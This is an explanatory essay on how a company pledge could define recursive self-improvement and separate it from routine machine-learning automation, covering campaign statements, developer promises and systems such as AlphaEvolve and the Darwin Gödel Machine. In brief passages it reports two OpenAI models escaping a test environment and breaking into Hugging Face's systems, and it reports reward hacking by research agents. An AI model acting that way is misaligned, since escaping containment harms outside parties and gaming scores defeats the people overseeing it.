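# How to define recursive self-improvement in a company pledge: telling it apart from ordinary machine learning automation

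## What self-improving AI means and how a model is built

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The idea is decades old, but Conitzer observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it stayed abstract and futuristic until recent systems became good enough at programming, mathematics and sustained research to make it plausible. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is narrower. People set a goal and a range of options, and software searches that range for good model designs or training settings.

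Recursive self-improvement and ordinary machine learning automation overlap, because software that finds a better model design does part of the work of building AI. This overlap matters to anyone drafting a pledge, an organisation's public commitment not to do something or to stop when a stated condition is met. Some campaigners, experts and governments want developers to refuse or limit recursive self-improvement, but developers already automate much of their work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

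### From Good's machine to Anthropic's successors

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a sufficiently good machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes the passage at length, including Good's guess that people would probably build such a machine before the twentieth century ended, which did not happen. Good also wrote in the passage that the machine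 would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it.

This argument requires a machine that does design work, but the machine doesn't have to alter itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that Good described a feedback process in technological development, which AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can carry out together.

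The idea of a program rewriting its own code comes more from later writers. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new code is better. Nobody has built a full one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would need complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. In a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, described recursion as what happens when people give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) counts that post among the early writing on the subject.

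Anthropic's June 2026 account of recursive self-improvement is closer to Good's than to Schmidhuber's. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, applies the term to "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The essay divides the company's history into stages. Staff first wrote everything by hand, then copied snippets from chatbots, then used agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The essay gives no date for a possible later stage, "closing the loop", in which agents would build and train models themselves. Anthropic said it had not reached that stage.

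Some other developers apply the phrase to any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others reserve it for full autonomy, according to the Associated Press report *What is recursive self-improvement?* (Fortune, 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that in a modest sense it has been happening for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. If a company promised to refuse recursive self-improvement but didn't define it, the company would already be in breach under the loose definition, but could automate nearly everything under the strict one.

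### Three things under one name

The research literature is no more precise. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found a shared vocabulary, with terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve", used for very different ambitions. A pledge has to distinguish at least three of these ambitions.

One kind of self-improving AI is a program that edits its own code or weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that store what a neural network has learnt. The Gödel machine is the pure case. Existing methods include training a model on data it generated, and test-time training, which changes the weights while the model is in use. A program can also edit itself without improving. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, puts polymorphic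 computer viruses on its lowest level because they rewrite their own code but get no better at anything. Yampolskiy's "weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the "strong" form improves the system's ability to improve itself.

A model can also improve its scaffold, the ordinary software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions (Chen and colleagues call this a "harness"). A language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory. Because a scaffold is readable text and code, an agent can edit it as easily as an engineer can, without changing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues consider this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. The survey also warns that much of what looks like a model improving itself is improvement in the scaffold, so a better score does not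 show that the model has become more capable.

Self-improving AI can also mean an AI workforce that builds the next model. This workforce would consist of research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps with little human help. They would produce a successor model, meaning a later model that developers train or substantially change with the help of an earlier one. The agents and the successor are separate systems, and building the successor may leave the agents unchanged. Good and Anthropic both describe this kind of self-improvement.

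All three can happen without recursion. For recursion, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system keep its modifications and use the revised system in later improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes finer distinctions. A chatbot that corrects its draft and then forgets the correction has made a local improvement. An agent that saves a better version of its own scaffold has adapted persistently. Development becomes recursive when a change alters the procedures that generate, test or admit future changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) draws similar distinctions, and a drafter could use the two questions in its title unchanged.

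### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). The steps below overlap, and developers go back and forth between them, but each involves a different kind of automation.

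**Data.** Developers collect very large amounts of text, code and other material and filter out what is useless. Automation at this stage means that models write new training examples and rank or discard existing ones. *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (Pickering, 2026) accepts that these uses are real but denies that they amount to self-improvement. A model that trains repeatedly on its own raw output stops improving or gets worse. To avoid this, Genewein and colleagues describe a method in which the model uses extra computation to produce better answers than it would give immediately, and developers then train the next model on those answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, used this kind of loop to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go while its design stayed fixed. Improvement can therefore recur through data without any change to the model's code, and a definition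 that mentions only code will miss it.

**Architecture.** A network's architecture determines what its layers compute and how they connect. Most current models use variants of the transformer design. Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each correction during training. Architecture is the main focus of AutoML. In neural architecture search, people list the permitted components and choose a score, and a program then tries combinations and keeps those that score well. Genewein and colleagues class this, along with automated hyperparameter tuning, as a weak recursive loop that is arguably running already. In newer systems, a language model writes the candidates as programs. People still supply the score, but the range of possible candidates is much harder to describe in advance.

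**Pre-training code.** Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across the whole dataset. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training program calculates how each weight affected the average loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times across many chips. Automation at this step means that an AI system writes, debugs or reviews that program. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, writes most of the code the company merges and that an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it is merged, but an outsider can't tell from this who decided what the program should do.

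A pre-trained network continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, largely by rewarding some outputs over others. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. When a program can't check the answers, developers use human ratings or a second model that grades the first.

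Automation can replace the rater, generate the problems or run the whole training recipe. Chen and colleagues describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Over four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Because people had fixed the objective and the search space beforehand, the system is AutoML by the usual definition. It is also a closed loop, a development cycle in which an AI system proposes, runs and adopts changes to its successor without a human decision in between. A pledge that permits AutoML and forbids closed loops therefore has to specify which rule applies to a system that is both.

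**Evaluation.** Developers test the model for ability, reliability and danger. These tests inform the developer's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. Such policies can change. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, the company dropped its central promise in February 2026, which was never to train a system without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

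In automated evaluation, models write the test questions and grade the answers. These grades can be too high. In ResearchArena, a study that Chen and colleagues summarise, coding agents carried out research and wrote it up. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as high as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviews, and reviews that included the code and data, showed that these scores were too high. An employee's approval of a model may therefore be a weak check if it is based on automated grades.

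**Computing infrastructure.** Training uses data centres full of specialised chips, and software that divides the work among the chips and recovers from failures. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and tests programs, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, better scheduling for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. It is hard to place in a definition of recursive self-improvement because it makes the infrastructure for training successor models more efficient without editing itself or a successor. Chips still take time to manufacture, which Genewein and colleagues expect to dampen any loop that depends on new hardware.

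**Starting a run and adopting its result.** Someone has to commit the chips to a large training run, usually after smaller experiments, and someone has to decide what to do with the resulting model. A company can adopt the model by releasing it to the public or by using it internally to help build the next one. Outsiders may never hear about internal use. These decisions are automated when a system launches runs and adopts the best resulting models on its own authority.

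Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In the third, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls under the second, and developers have some reason to keep that arrangement. SoundnessBench, which the survey cites, tested twelve frontier models on judging 1,099 research proposals and found them consistently too optimistic to do the initial screening on their own. Anthropic likewise wrote in June 2026 that people were still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

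A developer can therefore automate almost every step but leave the decisions to people, or automate the decisions for one small model and little else. The phrase "human involvement" applies to both cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that anyone who discusses autonomous recursive self-improvement should specify how much humans are involved and where.

### What the "self" refers to

In November 2026 Salvaggio objected that the "self" in the phrase is unclear. The argument starts from a remark by Chen and colleagues that anyone who builds an improvement loop assumes an automatic signal can stand in for a person's judgment. On this view, companies that describe a system as improving itself are describing a set of specific replacements, such as an automatic check or a grading model, each only as good as its signal. Something has to generate the signal, and something has to change it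 when it stops being useful. Whether the "self" includes those parts, and what the system can do, both depend on where the speaker draws the system's boundary.

Genewein and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "self" in a purely structural way, to mean that the process refers back to itself, and that they would accept "recursive auto-improvement" just as well. The term therefore doesn't require the machine to have a self in the philosophical sense, but whoever drafts the pledge must still say what belongs to the process.

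A clause against "AI that improves itself" would arguably permit a developer to build its next model with a rival's research agents, or to split the work between a coding model, a grading model and a search program, because no system in either arrangement improves itself. The same clause would prohibit an agent from tidying its own saved notes. A usable definition can leave out the word "itself", but it has to name the work that AI systems perform, the later system that the work changes, the signal used to judge the change, and the person, if there is one, who decides to adopt it.

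Salvaggio also doubts that such loops would get far, arguing that agents copied from one trained model tend to converge on the same ideas. Chen and colleagues report evidence of this narrowing, but also an exception. Partway through, A-Evolve-Training detected that its internal score no longer tracked outside performance and changed its search accordingly. The dispute matters much less for the wording of a pledge than for forecasts, since a company can promise not to attempt something that might not work.

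## What organisations have been asked to refuse, and what a workable pledge must specify

Scientists, campaigners and governments have called for limits on advanced AI, but their requests differ in what a developer would have to stop doing. Some requests don't mention recursive self-improvement.

An early request came from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the group's red lines, meaning limits that no AI system should cross.

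In September 2025 two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Four months before the deadline, governments had not done so, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

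Several more statements appeared around the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers. Three days later CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, responded with *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* by its president, Aguirre (2026), and *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* by its policy director, Brakel (2026). It followed in November with *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

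| Statement | What developers should stop or limit | Who should judge | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | AI able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Domestic regulators and an international audit | How much approval and assistance is enough |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Nothing specific in the call. One example in its FAQ is AI capable of "significantly improving" itself without human authorization | National regulators and an international verification body | "Significantly", and which red lines governments should adopt |
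| President of the Republic of Finland and other leaders, 21 September 2026 | Nothing specific. States would meet when AI crosses "capability thresholds" | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a new international institution | Which capabilities, at what level |
| AI Safety Connect, 24 September 2026 | Limit "AI that improves itself" until developers can do it safely | An independent authority and independent auditors | The threshold, and what "safely" means |
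| Aguirre, 24 September 2026 | Halt the development of recursive self-improvement | Each country, through licensing | What the term covers |
| Brakel, 28 September 2026 | "Immediately limit the use" of it until research makes it safe | Independent, binding oversight | How much use is acceptable, and which research would suffice |
| Future of Life Institute, 18 November 2026 | Stop "the drive" for "AI that can build itself" | Nobody named, though it asks for binding legislation | Whether "the drive" includes research and present-day coding tools |

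### How the requests differ

The Beijing red line concerns what a system can do, so a developer could break it just by owning a sufficiently capable research agent, even if nobody ever set that agent to work on AI. A company can promise what it will do with an agent much more easily than what the agent could do. The red line does also cover "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it applies even to agents that build a separate successor and leave themselves unchanged.

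The example in the Global Call's FAQ resembles the Beijing rule but requires only human authorisation, not human assistance as well. This difference affects systems such as A-Evolve-Training. People set its limits in advance, which arguably counts as authorisation, but nobody assisted while it ran, so the Beijing rule arguably forbids it. Neither text specifies whether one approval can cover weeks of automated changes. The Global Call's organisers say they endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

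The Future of Life Institute's requests changed within a week. Aguirre asked for a halt to development, and Brakel asked for a limit on use. A halt would end experiments that a limit on use might allow, and the safety research Brakel wants could require some of them. The institute also signed AI Safety Connect's statement in favour of a limit. These may be differences of emphasis between colleagues, but a company trying to comply would not know whether to close its research programme or shrink it.

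Organisations also disagree about what "recursive" means. In November the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's recursive loop was "in full swing", citing the company's disclosure that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The definition Anthropic used in June requires full autonomy, so under that definition the figure doesn't show recursive self-improvement.

The leaders' call does not mention self-improvement. Brakel raised the subject when responding to the call, and attributed the request for a limit to Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. A developer could do everything the 22 signatories ask of companies, including testing models before deployment and giving independent evaluators access, and still let AI agents design its next model. A drafter who cites the call as support for a ban is therefore reading too much into it.

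There is more agreement about who should judge. AI Safety Connect and its partners object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common, independently verified threshold. Türk has also asked for independent verification, which The Next Web describes as the demand the industry has resisted most consistently. That resistance may be weakening, since Brakel reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors in September 2026. Inspectors would still need a rule to apply, and none of these statements contains one.

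### What developers have promised

In their statements, the campaigners do not say that any developer has promised to refuse recursive self-improvement. Several developers have conditional limits in their frontier safety frameworks, but a limit that applies only above some level of danger is a narrower commitment than a refusal.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays that mentioned slowing AI development, and some news outlets reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI more competent than people at everything), replied in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that neither company had made a concrete commitment. ControlAI quotes Anthropic as favouring a way for the world "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". OpenAI's essay, co-written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that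 an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The essay also restated the company's goal to "build an automated AI researcher".

ControlAI also accuses both companies of deliberately appealing to opposing audiences. The quotations can't establish that motive, but they do support the narrower complaint. Both describe something the world might do together, and neither identifies an act that the company itself will avoid.

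In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By mid-September, chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. That month Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company could cite those words to justify either stopping work on recursive self-improvement or continuing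 it.

Microsoft has come closer to a promise, though it concerns loss of control rather than self-improvement as such. In November 2025 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI) and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Five weeks later he pledged that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reported. Together, these remarks allow Microsoft to pursue RSI until someone decides that a system might escape control, but they do not specify who decides or on what evidence.

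In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct about keeping people in meaningful control of superintelligence. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, describes it as a set of principles for model behaviour that bans certain actions. Rules for a model's behaviour do not replace rules for its developer, because an obedient model can help train its successor whenever an employee asks, unless a rule forbids that task. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also separates red lines on AI behaviours from red lines on how people use AI, and places self-improvement among the behaviours. However, when a company assigns agents to build its next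 model, people are using AI, and a pledge has to bind those people.

### Clune's case for building self-improving AI

Some researchers think that developers should not refuse to work on self-improving AI. Jeff Clune, who co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, argues this in an undated essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Clune accepts that the risks are tremendous, and co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* that called for humanity to prioritise AI safety. But Clune expects the benefits of superintelligence to outweigh the risks. For example, it could cure diseases and supply people's needs with less damage to the environment.

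Clune also believes that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so researchers who care about safety should help build it well. Another argument is that self-improvement can make AI safer. Clune and colleagues have worked on methods such as Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates varied hostile prompts to expose a model's weaknesses.

The argument from benefits depends on whether people could get those benefits another way. Aguirre argues that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and drive scientific discovery. If he is right, refusing recursive self-improvement would sacrifice fewer benefits than Clune supposes, although any delay would still harm people who are ill now. The claim that someone will eventually build the technology anyway is a weaker reason to build it, because one more company can bring the date forward, leaving less time for safety research. Any pledge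 also faces the separate problem that refusing might simply let less careful rivals take the lead.

Clune's safety argument affects drafting most directly. A program that searches for a model's weaknesses and reports them does not change the model. Clune also wants such methods to help patch the weaknesses automatically, and a patch may change the model's weights. If an agent finds a flaw, retrains the model and deploys the new version, the safety work has become a closed loop. A pledge can permit the search and still require a person to approve the patch.

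### Seven things a pledge must state

A drafter has to supply what the public statements leave out. A pledge must state whose systems it covers, which act the company refuses to perform, what triggers the pledge, what evidence counts, who judges, how the company will respond, and how the pledge can be changed.

A pledge that covers only the company's released products leaves out the systems that matter most here, because a developer can use an internal model to build the next one. Nolan describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The pledge should therefore cover internal models, as well as subsidiaries, contractors and models the company rents from others.

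A pledge needs to name the act being refused, with a specific verb and object. "Pursue recursive self-improvement" is too vague because it could describe anything from a research programme to a purchase of chips, whereas a company either does or doesn't "let an AI system choose and adopt changes to a successor model". The second wording also avoids the problem in the Beijing wording, which depends on what a system could do if asked.

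The next element to specify is the trigger, the observable condition that brings the commitment into force. An essay in Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026) says that developers must avoid systems that can "endlessly improve". Nobody could observe that condition, because a system that had improved a hundred times might stop improving at the next attempt. AI Safety Connect's phrase "until it can be done safely" describes when a limit should end, but gives no measurement for determining when that point has been reached. Some pledges need no trigger because the company refuses the act from the day it signs, and the text should state this plainly.

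On evidence, a workable pledge must specify which records the company has to keep and what happens when they are missing. The Beijing scientists put the burden on developers to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that they will not cross a red line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that developers must make this case to domestic authorities. If a pledge adopts the same burden of proof, a missing approval log counts against the company. Without that burden, a developer benefits from keeping poor records.

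A chief executive who wants to launch a model is badly placed to judge whether the evidence shows that the launch breaks the pledge, so the pledge should name someone else to judge it. AI Safety Connect and its partners want auditors, not companies, to set the scope of tests and incident investigations, and they want auditors to be free to publish their findings. A company can give auditors these powers by contract without waiting for a law. The pledge should also name who decides when the company and the person judging the evidence disagree about what a word means.

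A pledge should describe the company's response specifically enough for an outsider to check. "Halt" might mean stopping one training run, withdrawing a model from internal use or closing a whole programme. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A pledge needs that level of detail, as well as a time limit for acting and the conditions for starting again.

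Finally, a pledge must state how the company can change it. Anthropic withdrew its central safety promise in February 2026, which showed that a company can rewrite a voluntary commitment. A drafter can require several months' public notice, a written reason and the consent of an outside body. The old terms should still apply to any training run already under way. Otherwise, a company could amend the pledge during a run that would have broken it.

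### Five tests for a boundary

The refused act is the hardest of the seven to write, because it must separate permitted automation from what the company refuses. A good boundary can be checked in records, permits ordinary tools, covers the dangerous case, applies early enough and is hard to evade by relabelling.

If a company promises that people will always have the main idea for a new training method, an auditor can't verify it. An engineer may have picked up the idea in a conversation with a model, and the auditor couldn't tell from any log whose idea it was. If the company instead promises that a named employee will sign off each change to the training recipe, the auditor can check for the signatures, and a missing one proves a breach. The check doesn't show whether the employee understood the change.

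A pledge that defines recursive self-improvement too broadly will disrupt harmless work. A team that maintains a spam filter might leave a program running overnight to try fifty training settings and keep the best. A ban on "AI that improves AI" arguably covers that program. Staff would then have to stop using a routine tool, or the company would have to interpret its pledge so loosely that it no longer restrained anything.

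A boundary can also fail to cover the danger it is meant to prevent. A company might promise never to release a model that AI agents had designed. Its agents could still design a model for internal use, that model could design a better one, and so on for years. The company would have kept its promise while running the process that campaigners want it to refuse.

The timing of checks also matters. If agents needed six weeks to produce each generation of a model, and the company checked its trigger once a year, eight generations could pass between checks. A check made only after training would also come late, though by less, because by then the new model exists and employees may already be using it. However, an early boundary will stop some projects that would have turned out to be harmless.

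Relabelling is easiest when the boundary depends on a name the company chooses. A developer that had promised not to let any AI system train a successor model could call the next model an update to the current one. A drafter can reduce this risk by basing the boundary on something measurable, such as the amount of computing used to change a model's weights. Compliance is then easier to check from records, but a developer could stay under the limit by splitting one large training run into ten small ones, so the pledge would have to count related runs together.

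## Drawing the line at automated architecture search

A pledge against recursive self-improvement could simply forbid software from searching for better AI models, but this would also forbid searches that developers have run for at least a decade. Exempting everything people call AutoML would allow too much, because the term covers both a program that tries fifty training settings and an agent that rewrites the software doing the search.

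### How neural architecture search works

A neural architecture search has a search space, a proposer that picks candidates from it, a step that trains and scores each candidate, and an update that makes the proposer better at picking. Zoph and Le used this method at Google Brain to design networks that classify small images (*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

The search space was a list of choices for each layer. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image to detect patterns. The filters could be 1, 3, 5 or 7 units high and 1, 3, 5 or 7 wide, and a layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 of them. That makes 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network had about 10²⁷ possible designs, even before counting the ways to connect the layers. Anyone could still check whether a given design was in the search space, even though there were too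 many designs to inspect them all.

A small neural network, called the controller, proposed each design one choice at a time. The program built the proposed network, trained it on 45,000 images and scored it on 5,000 others. After each batch of designs, the program updated the controller's weights. Each design moved the weights in the direction (R − b) ∇ log P, where P is the probability the controller had given to that design, R is the design's score and b is a running average of earlier scores. This made the controller more likely to repeat the choices in a design that beat the average and less likely to repeat those in a design that fell below it.

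The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors at once, and took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The best network misclassified 3.65% of test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the previous best model of a similar type. A 2018 method called ENAS made searches require much less computation through weight sharing. Candidate networks reuse one set of trained weights, so the program doesn't have to train each of them from scratch.

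Searches over training settings work in much the same way, and Zoph and Le described them as widely used in 2016. A ban on automated search would therefore forbid a practice that was routine before current AI models existed, including running a search overnight to tune a spam filter.

### Language models as proposers

A language model that writes candidates as code can go beyond a fixed search space. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training script of a small language model and trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and reverts it otherwise.

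Agents that can rewrite code do not always find better models than programs that choose from a list of settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script and let conventional search programs tune them for 24 hours. Agents that could edit the whole script got the same computing time. The score measured prediction error, so lower was better, and every method started at about 0.991. The best conventional program reached 0.9768, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. No code-editing agent beat the best conventional program on average, though newer models might. A hybrid of the two approaches did best, at 0.9739. Being able to edit code did help the agents. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, an agent reached 0.9814 by editing the script but only 0.9904 when it could change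 only the 14 settings.

Code-writing systems also do a lot of ordinary tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote programs to raise a score. The most common edit was changing a numerical setting, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A pledge that banned every search involving a language model would therefore forbid many edits that a conventional program could have made.

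AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, shows why it matters when the code being rewritten belongs to an AI developer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's design. A user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that may change and writes a function that scores new versions. The agent then draws earlier versions from a database and gives them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. It runs each edited program through easier tests first and harder ones later, stores the result and repeats. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

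The user sets the goal but doesn't list the options. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for new activation functions, the simple formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs. Earlier searches had combined a few predefined operations, whereas AlphaEvolve could write any function. Setting the goal can itself be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining what they asked AlphaEvolve for, because early results exposed constraints they had left out.

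Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini had helped speed up its own training. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of this feedback loop took months. If every round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds.

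Google has since made more use of the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls it a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training code heavily. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) says that any Google Cloud customer can now use the system, so a company that signs a pledge may be renting its search software from another developer.

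A blanket exemption for AutoML would cover all of this. People set AlphaEvolve's goal and mark the code it may change, so a company could plausibly call every run AutoML. It could then run AlphaEvolve on each part of its training software, use the improved software to train a better model, and put that model inside AlphaEvolve for the next round. Novikov and colleagues suggest going further by training the next models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

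### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent that edits its own scaffold can use the improvement at once, whereas AlphaEvolve affects its successor slowly, through the training of a new model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a self-editing agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, using tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It began as a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The system tested this copy on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

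After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, another benchmark, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The model's weights never changed. The gains came from the scaffold, to which the agent had added more precise editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. The improved scaffold also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, from 19% to 59.5%.

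In a control experiment for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote every modification. Gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that much of the full system's progress came from using improved agents to write the next round of modifications. People set the benchmarks and the rules for choosing agents from the archive, and the system could change neither. An exemption for any search with a human-set goal would therefore cover the Darwin Gödel Machine.

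AIDE² is the most informative system of 2026 because its developers measured separately whether an improved agent is also a better improver. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for AI research tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's scaffold. The system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent then scores higher on data it has never seen.

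Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the production agent. It also did less reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. On a separate set of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%.

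Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but the production agent filled the outer role for all eight days, and the improved agents never did any editing. To find out whether they would edit better, the researchers ran what they call an ignition test. They put an agent from midway through the run into the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, and did the same with the production agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the midway agent and 0.782 with the production agent. With so few runs, the test could not show that either agent was the better improver.

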